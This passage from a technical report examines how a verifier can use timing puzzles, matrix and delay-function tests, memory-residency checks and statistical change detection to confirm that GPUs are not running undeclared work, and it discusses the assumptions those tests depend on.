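Research on cryptocurrencies offers another way. Ozisik, Bissias and Levine (2017), in *Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains*, propose that miners, who run proof-of-work computations for a reward, report the lowest hash value they have found at regular intervals. If hashes are spread evenly between zero and $S$, the lowest of $\theta$ tries averages about $S/\theta$. Averaging the reported values to get $\bar V$ therefore gives an estimate of the tries per interval:

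$$\hat\theta = \frac{S}{\bar V}$$

Ozisik and colleagues tested the estimate on a simulated miner with 40, 240, 480 and 720 reports, and it became more accurate with each increase. By the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule, the typical error is about 16% with 40 reports and 4% with 720. A GPU verifier could use the same scheme. Each report would give about as much information as one solution, but the estimate would depend on the hash value instead of its exact arrival time, so variable network delays would probably matter less. *Bobtail* (2017), a proposal for making the intervals between cryptocurrency blocks steadier, also uses an average of low hashes. For each block, the average of the several lowest hashes found across the whole network must be below a target.

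None of this helps if the honest rate drifts. Ozisik and colleagues note that miners' hash rates change during the day, for example with the price of electricity. A GPU's rate also changes with its temperature and clock speed. To detect a 1% drop, the verifier must know the honest rate to much better than 1%. Measuring it to within 0.1% would take about a million solutions, or 17 hours at 0.06 seconds each, with the GPU running at a constant speed throughout. This seems unrealistic for an ordinary air-cooled card, so the last row of the table is best read as a limit that no practical test will reach.

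### Stopping early

In the fixed-sample test, the verifier can already stop early when a GPU is slow, because the GPU fails once the time limit has passed, however many answers are still missing. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which can stop early with either a pass or a fail.

To distinguish an honest rate $\lambda_0$ from half that rate, the verifier keeps a running score:

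$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_0 t - K \ln 2$$

where $t$ is the time since the start and $K$ is the number of solutions so far. The score climbs while the verifier waits and drops by 0.69 whenever an answer arrives. It is the logarithm of a ratio, namely how much more probable the observed answers would be at half speed than at full speed. For 5% errors of each kind, the verifier declares the GPU slow when $L$ reaches $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, and honest when it falls to $-2.94$.

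Wald's test then takes about 14 mean solve times on average to reach a decision on an honest GPU, instead of 23. For a GPU at half speed, it takes about 17, while the fixed-sample test takes 31 to fail it. At 80 puzzles a minute, this cuts the time to detect the slow GPU from 24 seconds to 13. For a 10% drop, Wald's test needs a little under 500 solutions on average, about half of the 975 in the table.

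Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. An unlucky run can still last longer than the fixed test, and long runs are more likely when the true rate lies between the two that the verifier is comparing. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of later work in the field, states that the 1948 result requires the observations to be independent and identically distributed. Fresh salts make the luck in each puzzle independent, but a GPU that is slowly warming up still breaks the condition.

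### Watching for a change

Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision, but a verifier who watches a GPU all day must detect undeclared work that may begin at any time. A long average can miss short periods of such work. At 80 puzzles a minute, 975 solutions cover about 12 minutes. If hidden work halves the rate for one of those minutes, the average falls by about 4%, well below the 10% drop that the test can reliably detect.

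In *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2018), smoothing the estimate of Bitcoin's total hash rate over about six months on either side of each date made a rapid increase seem to begin before it had. A verifier that averaged only past answers would instead see the change late.

The usual remedy is the cumulative sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It uses Wald's score but never lets it fall below zero:

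$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_0 T_n - \ln 2\right)$$

The verifier raises the alarm when the score $W$ reaches a threshold $h$. Because the score cannot fall below zero, hours of honest answers cannot offset a later slowdown. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (Polunchenko, 2016) explains that Page saw that the procedure is equivalent to running Wald's test repeatedly, with zero as the lower limit.

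*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice of threshold with simulated data whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 samples. The shift is too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 samples after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted much faster but also raised a false alarm at sample 112.

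For GPU puzzles, CUSUM can be fairly compared with the 23-solution test repeated back to back. On a GPU running at the minimum rate, 5% of those tests fail, so a false alarm occurs once every 460 solutions on average. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives a lower bound of $e^h$ observations on CUSUM's average run to a false alarm, where $h$ is the threshold, so $h = \ln 460 \approx 6.1$ is sufficient to match the repeated tests. This threshold is very cautious. If the verifier reads the score continuously, false alarms occur only about once in 3,000 solutions, and CUSUM catches a halved rate after about 35 mean solve times, compared with about 33 for the repeated tests. Lowering the threshold to 4.3 brings false alarms back to one in 460 solutions and cuts the delay to about 23 mean solve times, 30% less than the repeated tests take.

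Making false alarms rarer costs surprisingly little. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to errors in generated text, explains the reason in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change supplies an average amount of evidence $D$, and an average run of $\gamma$ observations between false alarms requires a total of about $\ln \gamma$. For solve times,

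$$D = \frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_1} - 1 - \ln\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_1}$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the rate after the change. A halved rate gives 0.31 units of evidence per solution, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds $\ln 10 / 0.31$, or about 7.5 solutions, to the delay. For a 10% drop, it adds about 400.

Xie and colleagues report that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for the worst-case delay, again assuming independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. But a verifier rarely knows how far hidden work will slow the puzzle. The score above is tuned to a halved rate and drifts upwards only if the rate falls by more than 28%, so it would be very slow to detect a steady 25% drop. A verifier worried about smaller slowdowns should tune the detector to the smallest one that matters, or run several detectors side by side.

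### Checks at random times

Continuous testing takes up GPU capacity, so Monfared and colleagues also propose checks at random times. They designed this schedule for their residency test, which times access to a block of data in the GPU's memory and needs only one answer per check. After each check, the verifier chooses the wait until the next one uniformly at random between zero and a maximum. Their experiments used a maximum of 120 seconds, which gives an average wait of 60 seconds.

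Consider a hidden job that lasts 30 seconds. If it starts at a random moment, the probability that a check falls within it is

$$\frac{1}{60}\int_0^{30}\left(1 - \frac{x}{120}\right)dx \approx 44\%$$

The alternative is a memoryless schedule, which has exponentially distributed gaps, so a check is always equally likely in the next second. With the same average gap, it would catch this job $1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 39\%$ of the time. Monfared and colleagues mention such schedules and see "no practical advantage" in them. They are right for jobs that start at random times, where their uniform schedule does slightly better.

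But the operator knows when a check has just taken place, because its GPU has just solved the puzzle. A job that starts immediately after a check has only a 25% chance of still running at the next one under the uniform schedule, compared with 39% under the memoryless one. The chance that ten such jobs each finish before the next check is about 6% under the uniform schedule and 0.7% under the memoryless one.

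The uniform schedule has an advantage for longer jobs because it never leaves a gap of more than 120 seconds, whereas about 14% of the memoryless gaps would be longer. For work that begins right after a check, the uniform schedule is better if the job lasts more than about 96 seconds. A memoryless schedule is better when short jobs are a concern and the operator may time them around the checks. A verifier could also add a maximum gap to a memoryless schedule, but this would make checks somewhat more predictable near the limit.

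A job can also overlap a check without being detected. Each check requires many answers to a hash puzzle, so a job that overlaps only the last few seconds may not slow the GPU enough for it to fail the check.

### False alarms across a fleet

A 5% error rate produces many false alarms in a large data centre with thousands of GPUs. If a verifier tests 10,000 honest GPUs every hour and each runs at the minimum rate, about 500 will fail each time. Even a single GPU tested hourly has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day.

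False alarms would make the real cases hard to find. Suppose ten of the 10,000 GPUs run hidden work that halves their solve rate. Each hour, the test would flag nine or ten of them along with about 500 GPUs that run no hidden work, so only about 2% of the flagged GPUs would be real cases.

The verifier can reduce false alarms by setting the minimum below the honest rate. If honest GPUs solve 100 puzzles a minute and the minimum is 80, the 23-solution test produces only about 20 false alarms an hour across the fleet. But a GPU then stays above the minimum if hidden work slows its puzzle solving by less than 20%. The test also detects a GPU slowed from 100 to 50 solutions a minute only about 75% of the time, down from 95%.

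Collecting more solutions avoids this trade-off. Limiting the whole fleet to about one false alarm a day means cutting the false-alarm rate per test from 5% to about 0.0004%. Detecting a halved solution rate then takes about 70 solutions per test instead of 23, which is less than a minute of work at 80 a minute. Detecting a 10% drop takes about 3,300 instead of 975, or around 40 minutes, so hourly testing would use most of the GPU's time.

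A large training run can also help the verifier, who can combine solutions from its many GPUs. If hidden work slowed 1,000 GPUs by 1% each, the 107,000 solutions needed to notice it would be only 107 per GPU. The verifier would still have to know the honest rate across the whole group to much better than 1%.

These figures count only errors caused by luck in the search. If luck were the only cause, retesting each failed GPU once would cut the 500 false alarms to about 25. But a cooling fault would slow many GPUs at once, and they would probably fail the second test too.

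## What do matrix, delay and memory tests add?

The Argon2id puzzle leaves the tensor cores idle, and because its search is random, a verifier needs hundreds of answers to notice a small slowdown. Monfared and colleagues built three more tests to address these weaknesses. The matrix test replaces the hash with a large matrix multiplication, the delay test has a fixed number of steps, and the memory test checks where the GPU keeps a block of data.

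### A puzzle for the tensor cores

The *matrix puzzle* works like Hashcash, except that every try includes a multiplication of two large matrices. The verifier sends a random seed, and the GPU hashes it to get a starting value $\sigma$. The GPU then repeats these steps:

1. Expand $\sigma$ into two pseudorandom matrices, $A$ and $B$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns.
2. Multiply them on the tensor cores to get $C = AB$.
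3. Hash the seed, $\sigma$ and the whole of $C$ together.
4. If the result is below the target, return $C$ and the number of the try. Otherwise, hash $\sigma$ to get the next value and start again.

If one hash in $2^d$ falls below the target, the puzzle takes $2^d$ multiplications on average. The seed determines the matrices, so the operator can't pick easy ones. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) instead lets the operator choose the matrices, so that the multiplication can also serve another purpose.

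Monfared and colleagues used matrices with $n = 32{,}768$ on an H100. Each of the $n^2$ entries of $C$ needs about $n$ multiplications and $n$ additions, so one product takes

$$2n^3 = 2 \times 32{,}768^3 \approx 7.0 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP}$$

At a peak of 835 trillion FLOP per second, the work takes about 84 milliseconds. The general-purpose cores complete about a sixteenth as many operations per clock cycle, so they would need well over a second. The solve rate therefore shows fairly clearly which kind of core was used.

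The three matrices take up about 8.6 GB if the inputs are 16-bit numbers and the output is 32-bit. The GPU does around 8,200 FLOP for each of those bytes, far above the roughly 214 needed to keep memory bandwidth from limiting the tensor cores. When the multiplication runs alone, it should therefore use nearly all of the tensor cores' capacity, as it must for its slowdown to give a valid upper limit on other work.

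In each try, the GPU also has to generate 4.3 GB of random input and hash 4.3 GB of output on its general-purpose cores. If both jobs ran at 100 GB per second, they would take about as long as the multiplication, and the tensor cores would be idle half the time unless the program overlapped the two. Larger matrices help, because the multiplication grows with $n^3$ and the hashing only with $n^2$.

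Solving can take a long time. Monfared and colleagues give the difficulty in one H100 experiment as 10. If that means $d = 10$, a solution takes 1,024 multiplications on average, or about 86 seconds at peak speed. The 23 solutions needed to detect a halved rate would then take more than half an hour. The verifier can lower $d$. At $d = 0$, every product counts as a solution and solve times no longer depend on chance, but the operator has to send every product and the verifier has to check it. With $d = 10$, the operator sends only about one product in a thousand, but solve times are random.

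### Checking a product without repeating it

The verifier could repeat the multiplication, but it would then need nearly as much computing power as the operator. Monfared and colleagues use a shortcut that the mathematician Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. After receiving $C$, the verifier draws a random vector $r$ whose $n$ entries are each 0 or 1, and compares

$$A(Br) \quad \text{with} \quad Cr$$

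If $C = AB$, then $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are equal. If $C$ is wrong, then $AB - C$ has at least one nonzero entry. Once the other entries of $r$ are fixed, at most one of the two possible values for the entry that multiplies this nonzero entry can make the error cancel out. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most one half, and passes $k$ rounds with fresh vectors with probability at most $2^{-k}$.

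Each round needs three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, which take $6n^2$ operations in total, or about 6.4 billion here. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, for a total of 32 billion operations. This is about 2,200 times fewer than one matrix multiplication takes, and about 2.2 million times fewer than a puzzle with 1,024 matrix multiplications takes. The verifier also has to regenerate $A$ and $B$ and hash $C$ once.

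Five rounds leave a chance of up to 3% that a wrong product passes. This seems high for a test that a state might want to evade. Twenty rounds would bring the chance below one in a million and still take about 550 times less computation than a multiplication.

Sending the answer is a bigger problem. $C$ has about 1.07 billion entries, so the GPU must return 4.3 GB in 32-bit numbers or 2.1 GB in 16-bit ones. Sending the 32-bit version takes 34 seconds over a 1 Gbit/s connection and about 0.09 seconds over a 400 Gbit/s one. If the clock runs until the whole matrix arrives, the test partly measures network speed.

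The verifier could instead ask for the winning hash first and the matrix afterwards, and stop timing when the hash arrives. The hash commits the operator to one particular $C$, so the matrix can safely arrive later. Monfared and colleagues' general procedure also allows the GPU to return only a hash. But without the matrix, the verifier can't use Freivalds' check and would have to redo the multiplication, reproducing every rounding error exactly.

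### The rounding problem

Freivalds' bound assumes exact arithmetic. By default, tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits, and these additions can introduce rounding errors. An honest GPU's $Cr$ may therefore differ slightly from $A(Br)$, and a verifier that requires exact equality would then reject the GPU's result.

Monfared and colleagues offer two remedies. The GPU could do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, where every result is exact. But tensor cores have no such mode, so a program would have to split each number into small pieces and do several multiplications instead of one. Alternatively, the verifier could accept any difference below a small tolerance. This would let slightly wrong products through, while the effort estimate assumes that each try requires a full, correct multiplication. The solve rate might then overstate how much work the tensor cores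 did. The choice of tolerance therefore affects security as well as accuracy, and Monfared and colleagues leave it open.

*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) accounts for rounding in its analysis of the check and replaces the zeros and ones in $r$ with random numbers from a normal distribution. The chance of missing an error after $k$ rounds is $p^k$, where $p$ is usually far smaller than one half but depends on the size of the error and the machine's precision. This works well for catching hardware faults, which can be large, but is less reliable for errors about as small as the rounding itself.

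A simpler option may be to fill $A$ and $B$ with whole numbers from −16 to 16. No sum can then exceed $32{,}768 \times 16^2 = 2^{23}$, and a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$. If the tensor cores keep full 32-bit precision while adding, nothing is rounded and the verifier can require an exact match. Such small numbers would also fit the H100's 8-bit modes, which run about twice as fast, so the verifier would have to base its maximum solve rate on those modes.

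### The H100 beside language models

Monfared and colleagues ran the matrix puzzle on an H100 at two difficulties and found exponentially distributed solve times, as with the hash puzzle. They then ran it alongside language models of different sizes and found that larger models slowed it more. They describe the delays as proportional to model size and attribute them to competition for the tensor cores and the small, fast memory inside each processing block.

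They also conclude that the puzzle isolates tensor-core activity from that of the general-purpose cores. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a language model uses both, and a larger model also tends to use more memory bandwidth and power. Elvinger and colleagues more than doubled a model's time per token by running it beside a program that only slept. A cleaner experiment would run the puzzle beside a program that loads only the tensor cores, and then beside one that doesn't use them.

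All the models were answering prompts. Training usually keeps the tensor cores busier, so it would presumably slow the matrix puzzle more. The matrix puzzle's advantage over Argon2id should be largest during training.

### Delay functions: a test without luck

A *verifiable delay function* is a computation whose steps must run one after another and whose result is quick to check. Monfared and colleagues use repeated squaring, which the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996 for puzzles that take a set time to solve. The GPU starts from a number $g$ and squares it $T$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number $N$:

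$$x_{i+1} = x_i^2 \bmod N, \qquad y = g^{2^T} \bmod N$$

$N$ is the product of two large secret primes. For example, if $N = 7 \times 11 = 77$ and $g = 4$, the sequence runs 4, 16, 25, 9 and then returns to 4, so three squarings give $y = 9$. Anyone who knows the factors 7 and 11 can work out in advance that the sequence repeats every four steps and jump straight to the millionth value. When $N$ has hundreds of digits, no practical method is known for finding such a shortcut without the factors, so the GPU has to do all $T$ squarings in order, and extra cores don't help.

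The result needs a proof, because a verifier without the factors would otherwise have to repeat the squarings. In the scheme by the cryptographer Benjamin Wesolowski that Monfared and colleagues adopt, a hash of the inputs selects a prime $\ell$. Dividing $2^T$ by $\ell$ gives a whole-number quotient and a remainder $r$. The GPU computes

$$\pi = g^{\lfloor 2^T/\ell \rfloor} \bmod N$$

and the verifier checks that

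$$\pi^{\ell} \cdot g^{r} \equiv y \pmod N$$

The exponents on the left add up to $2^T$, so an honest answer always passes. In the example, $T = 3$ and $\ell = 3$ give $8 = 2 \times 3 + 2$, so $\pi = 4^2 = 16$ and $r = 2$. Then $16^3 \times 4^2 = 65{,}536$, which leaves the expected remainder of 9 when divided by 77. For a realistic $\ell$ of a few hundred bits, the check takes several hundred multiplications, while the GPU may have done a million squarings.

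A verifier that generated $N$ itself knows its factors and can use the shortcut, so it doesn't need Wesolowski's proof. The proof is useful when the verifier doesn't know the factors, for example when several states want to check the same answer. In either case, the factors must stay hidden from the operator, who could otherwise use the shortcut to pass the test without doing the work.

One chain of squarings would use only a small fraction of a GPU, so Monfared and colleagues run many independent chains at once, each with its own starting number, and combine the proofs so that the verifier can check the whole batch with one equation. The answers are the chains' final values, which take up only 64 kilobytes for 256 chains with a 2,048-bit $N$, compared with gigabytes for a matrix product.

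As Monfared and colleagues added chains, the throughput of the general-purpose cores rose quickly and then levelled off. Before that plateau, other work could use the free cores without slowing the chains much. The verifier therefore needs enough chains to reach the plateau before it can use a slowdown to set a ceiling on other work, and even then the ceiling applies only to the general-purpose cores. The squarings also use little memory. Condrey notes in an Internet-Draft of May 2026 (a proposal that anyone can submit to the internet's standards body) that delay functions prove sequential time but aren't memory-hard.

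### Why the delay times vary so little

Monfared and colleagues timed 256 chains on a T4, with 100 runs at each of several values of $T$. The times clustered far more tightly than those of the hash puzzle and grew almost in proportion to $T$.

A delay function's run time varies less than a hash puzzle's because the amount of work is fixed. With $T = 2^{20}$, each chain always takes 1,048,576 squarings, whereas a hash puzzle takes a random number of tries. The remaining variation comes from the clock speed, GPU scheduling and the network.

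The delay function needs far fewer samples than the hash puzzle. Suppose its run times on an otherwise idle GPU have a standard deviation of 2%. A 10% drop in speed makes a run about 11% longer, which is more than five standard deviations, so a single run would normally reveal it. The hash puzzle needs about 975 solutions to detect the same drop. For a 1% drop, with the same 5% error rates, the delay function would need around 43 runs and the hash puzzle 107,000 solutions.

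Those 43 runs help only if the errors are independent, which they aren't while a GPU is warming up. The delay function mostly removes the problem of luck but still requires knowing the honest speed.

In a second experiment on the T4, Monfared and colleagues ran chains with $T = 2^{20}$ alone and alongside each of three models, TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama 2 that took up about 12 GB. They report that the run times were highly sensitive to competition for the general-purpose cores, and that the models affected the run times differently because some rely more on the tensor cores. A large model that relies mostly on the tensor cores could therefore affect the chains less than its size suggests.

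The paper's text gives 256 chains for this experiment, but the plot's caption gives 128. The number of chains affects how full the chip was before the models started.

### The residency test

The hash, matrix and delay tests all measure how fast the GPU computes. The *residency test* checks whether a given block of data is still in the GPU's own fast memory. It relies on the difference in speed between that memory and the link to the host:

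1. The verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory.
2. At an unpredictable time, it sends fresh salts.
3. The GPU uses the salts to scramble the block and feeds the data into many copies of Argon2id, in a keyed mode that mixes the block into every hash.
4. The GPU combines the results into one short digest and returns it.
5. The verifier checks the digest against its own copy of the data and compares the time with the expected range.

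The block has to be random, because an operator could compress or regenerate data with a pattern and store less of it.

Monfared and colleagues tested this on an H100 with a 60 GB block and plotted 550 measurements. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in host memory than when it was in the GPU's memory. The two groups of times did not overlap, so a single answer was enough to show which memory held the block. The gap also remained visible when the test ran remotely and when the GPU had read through the block shortly beforehand.

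The size of the gap is a little puzzling. Monfared and colleagues estimate it by dividing the block's size by the link's speed. NVIDIA lists 128 GB per second for the H100's link, but that figure counts both directions, so at most about 64 GB per second can flow into the GPU. At that rate, reading the whole block would take 0.94 seconds, compared with about 18 milliseconds from the fast memory. A gap of 350 milliseconds corresponds to reading only about 23 GB. The real gap may have been well above 350 milliseconds, or the GPU may have read only part of the block in each test.

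How well the tests detect smaller violations depends on how much of the block each one reads. If each test reads the whole block, moving 5 GB of it to the host adds about 80 milliseconds, which should be noticeable on a steady connection. If each test reads only a sample, the delay shrinks in proportion.

Monfared and colleagues record both the total time and the GPU's own measurement of its working time. A verifier that distrusts the operator can use only the total, because the other figure comes from the machine under test. They also scramble the block with a fingerprint based on small rounding differences between GPU models. The fingerprint can show which model of GPU produced an answer but not which individual chip, and they say it isn't a secure binding.

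### What fits in the remaining memory

In another experiment, the H100 had to hold the 60 GB block while it ran language models of different sizes. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needs 144 GB for its 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, so part of the block spilled into host memory and the answers were visibly slower than with the smaller models.

This is an easy case, since the model would not have fitted on an empty H100 either. An 80 GB card holding a 60 GB block still has 20 GB free. That is enough for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, or one with 32 billion at half a byte each, a common compressed format. Both take up about 16 GB.

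Training needs more memory, often around 16 bytes per parameter before counting intermediate results, so a single card with 20 GB free could train a model of roughly a billion parameters. But developers routinely divide large models among many GPUs. A thousand such cards have 20 TB free in total, enough by the same estimate for more than a trillion parameters. The block makes training slower and more awkward but doesn't prevent it.

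Filling a GPU's memory also doesn't limit how much arithmetic it can do. A matrix puzzle with $n = 32{,}768$ can keep the tensor cores busy in under 9 GB. With $n = 8{,}192$, the matrices take up only about half a gigabyte, and the GPU still does about 2,000 FLOP per byte. An H100 could therefore pass every residency test while its tensor cores ran at close to full speed. The test can show that the operator didn't use those 60 GB for something else when the check arrived. To cap arithmetic, the verifier would have to combine the residency test with the matrix puzzle.

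### Filling the memory completely

If a 60 GB block leaves room for other work, a verifier could try to fill all of the memory. Researchers had already studied this problem for small devices such as sensors, where the aim is to remove malicious software. In a *proof of secure erasure*, a device overwrites its memory with data that the verifier specifies and then proves that the data is there, so whatever was in the memory before must be gone.

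*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the method to a 2010 protocol by Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold, and the device returns a keyed hash of it. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device has to store everything before it can start the hash. The drawback is the amount of data to send. A 2011 protocol sends only a short seed, from which the device computes the data that fills its memory, but the computing time grows with the square of the memory size. A 2014 protocol is much faster but can guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

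Nearly all the early protocols also assume that the device can't communicate with anyone else during the test. That would be hard to guarantee for a GPU in a data centre, which has fast connections to thousands of others. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc et al., 2024) presented the first provably secure protocols that deter a device from getting outside help. The verifier asks for many small pieces of the data, and the device must return each one so quickly that it has no time to fetch it from elsewhere.

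In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, 71 timed requests verify that a device with 8 KB of memory has erased at least 90% of it, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes. They implemented seven protocols on three microcontrollers, each with at most 440 KB of memory. All seven protocols were feasible, although slow devices needed several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting. An H100 has about ten million times as much memory as the device in the example.

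*Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the company Amodo, describes an attempt at a data-centre-scale memory test, with tests on NVIDIA H200 hardware. It uses Bursuc and colleagues' method. The machine computes a long series of 32-byte labels, each a hash of several earlier ones, and keeps only those that would take many steps to recompute. The verifier then asks for random labels under a time limit. The test is secure if the machine can't recompute a missing label within the limit.

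The server's ordinary processor could compute about 40,900 hashes within a 1-millisecond limit, so every stored label has to require more hashes than that, and the tests used 65,536. This rule makes filling the memory slow, because the machine must compute many labels that it later discards. Filling 130 GiB in one piece would take about 61 hours, with over 2,000 labels computed for each one kept. Splitting the memory into smaller pieces makes this much faster. From the H200 measurements, samdorey estimates about 43 minutes for one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system.

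That estimate leaves out the disks. A 1 TB drive rated at 4,000 MB per second soon slowed and averaged only 160 MiB per second. Filling the 15 TB in a GB200 tray could take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might help. The operating system and drivers also need some space that the test can't erase, which samdorey hopes to keep below 1 GiB. Everything has to be full at the same time, or old data could survive in a part that the test hasn't reached yet.

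An erasure shows only that the old contents are gone at one moment. To show that a GPU does no other work over a longer period, the verifier would have to keep the memory full. An informal research note from December 2025 sketches how this might work, with a warning that the note probably contains major errors. In its simplest model, the operator has one computer with a fixed amount of memory. The verifier has the operator fill 99% of this memory with data that is slow to compute, then keeps asking questions whose answers depend on all of the data. An operator that had deleted more than a small part would have to recompute it and would answer late. The operator could therefore run only other computations that fit in the remaining 1%.

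On an H100, 1% of the memory is 0.8 GB. That is too little for most language models, since 400 million parameters at two bytes each would fill it. But half a gigabyte can be enough to keep the tensor cores busy, so a full memory alone doesn't show that the GPU is idle. The questions also have to take up the GPU's time. In the sketch, the computer answers each question by comparing the stored data with a fresh random string, which strains the memory but leaves the tensor cores free.

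The note doesn't resolve what happens if the operator keeps some of the data on a disk beside the GPU, or has an ordinary processor work out part of the answer. The disk seems manageable, because loading 0.8 GB from it at 10 GB per second takes 80 milliseconds, while the GPU can read its whole memory in about 24. Host memory is harder to deal with, since the link could deliver the same amount in about 13 milliseconds, and the verifier would need timings precise enough to notice that. The processor might also keep up with the GPU, because the comparison involves so little arithmetic. A question based on matrix multiplication would favour the GPU much more and would load the tensor cores too, but the note leaves its design open, as well as whether the scheme works on a real H100. For GPUs with no permitted work, switching them off is simpler.

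### The four tests compared

Monfared and colleagues rate how quickly each test detects a violation and how well it resists *outsourcing*, in which other hardware answers in place of the GPU under test. They rate the matrix puzzle's resistance as "medium" in their comparison table but "very high" in the text beside it. Both ratings can be defended, because ordinary processors are far too slow at large matrix multiplications, but any other GPU with tensor cores does them well. "Medium" is the safer rating for a verifier checking an operator that owns thousands of GPUs.

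| Test | Resource it measures | Detection time | Resistance to outsourcing, as Monfared and colleagues rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle (Argon2id) | Memory bandwidth and general-purpose cores | Long, because luck makes many solutions necessary | High |
| Matrix puzzle | Tensor cores | Long, for the same reason | Medium in the table, very high in the text |
| Delay function | General-purpose cores | Medium, with a predictable time per run | Medium |
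| Residency test | Space in the GPU's fast memory | Short, with one answer per check | High |

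## What must hold for a passed test to mean anything?

A GPU passes a timing test by returning enough valid answers in time. To conclude that the chip had little capacity left for other work, the verifier must also know how fast that GPU model can possibly solve the puzzle, and that the GPU it named did the solving. The salt must be fresh, the verifier must time the answers on its own clock with a tight allowance for network delay, and its list must include every relevant GPU. Any of these assumptions can be false even when every answer is valid and on time.

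### The fastest possible solve rate

Suppose the verifier believes that a GPU can solve at most 100 puzzles a minute, and it observes 100. If the operator's program is 20% faster than the verifier's, the GPU could have solved 120. It needed only 100/120, or 83%, of its capacity to pass, so about 17% of the chip was free. In general, a program that is faster by a fraction $g$ leaves a share of

$$1 - \frac{1}{1+g}$$

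free, which is about 5% for a 5% faster program and a third for a 50% faster one. A clock speed above the one the verifier assumed has the same effect. More samples don't help, because the verifier measured the solve rate correctly and compared it with the wrong maximum.

For the matrix puzzle, the verifier could calculate the maximum from the chip's published peak speed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ran 16-bit matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA A100 and reached about 247 trillion operations per second, while the published peak is 312 trillion. A verifier that assumed the published peak would conclude that an honest GPU running at 247 trillion might have 21% of its capacity free. A verifier that assumed the measured speed would miss up to 21% of the GPU's capacity if the operator had a program that reached the peak. With 8-bit numbers, the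 gap between measured and published speed was 51%.

Better programming can narrow the gap. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, wrote a checksum program for the A100 directly in the chip's binary instructions and reached 99% of its peak instruction rate. They report that it was about 230% faster than the same code after NVIDIA's own assembler had optimised it as far as it could. If that means 3.3 times the speed, a verifier that had calibrated its test with the assembler's version would have left 70% of the chip free. But their checksum uses simple integer instructions, and Argon2id would be harder to tune because it spends much of its time moving data to and from memory.

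A program that runs at the chip's peak may still not be the fastest, since another method might need fewer instructions. *Pioneer*, a 2005 paper by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, describes a timing test for ordinary processors and leaves proving that its own program is the fastest possible as an open problem. A verifier can only search hard for faster programs and leave a margin for any it hasn't found.

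### Which chip did the work?

A valid answer to a hash puzzle shows that some machine did the hashing. If other hardware answered all the puzzles, the named GPU could have been completely free for other work.

Monfared and colleagues expect this kind of outsourcing to make response times longer or more variable, but they report no experiment in which other hardware solved the puzzles. Their expectation is reasonable for ordinary processors doing large matrix multiplications, but much less so for another GPU in the same building. A network trip inside a data centre usually takes well under a millisecond, while a puzzle takes perhaps 60 milliseconds or more, so the response time would hardly change.

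The fingerprint in their residency test is meant to rule out at least other types of hardware. It works because computers round after each step of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the result. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, but adding the two ones together first gives 2,050. GPU models add up long sums in different orders, partly because NVIDIA's libraries choose different programs for different models.

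The fingerprint works as follows:

1. The GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers on a fixed input. It repeats this with the data grouped in several ways, so that the library uses several different programs.
2. The small deviations between the results form a list of errors.
3. The GPU hashes this list into a short identifier.
4. In the residency test, the GPU uses the identifier as a key to scramble the whole block of data before it computes its answer.

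A different GPU model would make different rounding errors and scramble the block differently, so its answer would be wrong. But two H100s running the same software make the same errors and get the same identifier, because the errors depend on the design of the chip and its libraries, not on the individual unit. A library update could presumably change the errors too, so the verifier would have to require a specific software version.

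Monfared and colleagues' threat model explicitly allows outsourcing to identical GPUs. That makes sense for a customer who has paid for an H100 and doesn't care which one does the work. But it is a serious gap for a treaty inspector, because a second H100 could solve the puzzles in place of one that is training a model.

Testing all the GPUs at the same time partly solves this problem, because the inspector no longer needs to know which GPU solved which puzzle. Suppose 1,000 identical GPUs together solve puzzles at 95% of their combined maximum rate. If no hardware outside the group helped, they had at most 5% of their capacity left, the equivalent of 50 GPUs. However, the whole group must stop its declared work during the test.

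### Fresh salts and the verifier's clock

The salts must be fresh. Otherwise, the operator could solve the puzzles in advance, and the verifier would learn nothing from the answers about the GPU's load during the test. This is the easiest condition to guarantee, because the verifier controls the salts completely. It needs a good source of randomness and must keep each salt secret until the puzzle begins.

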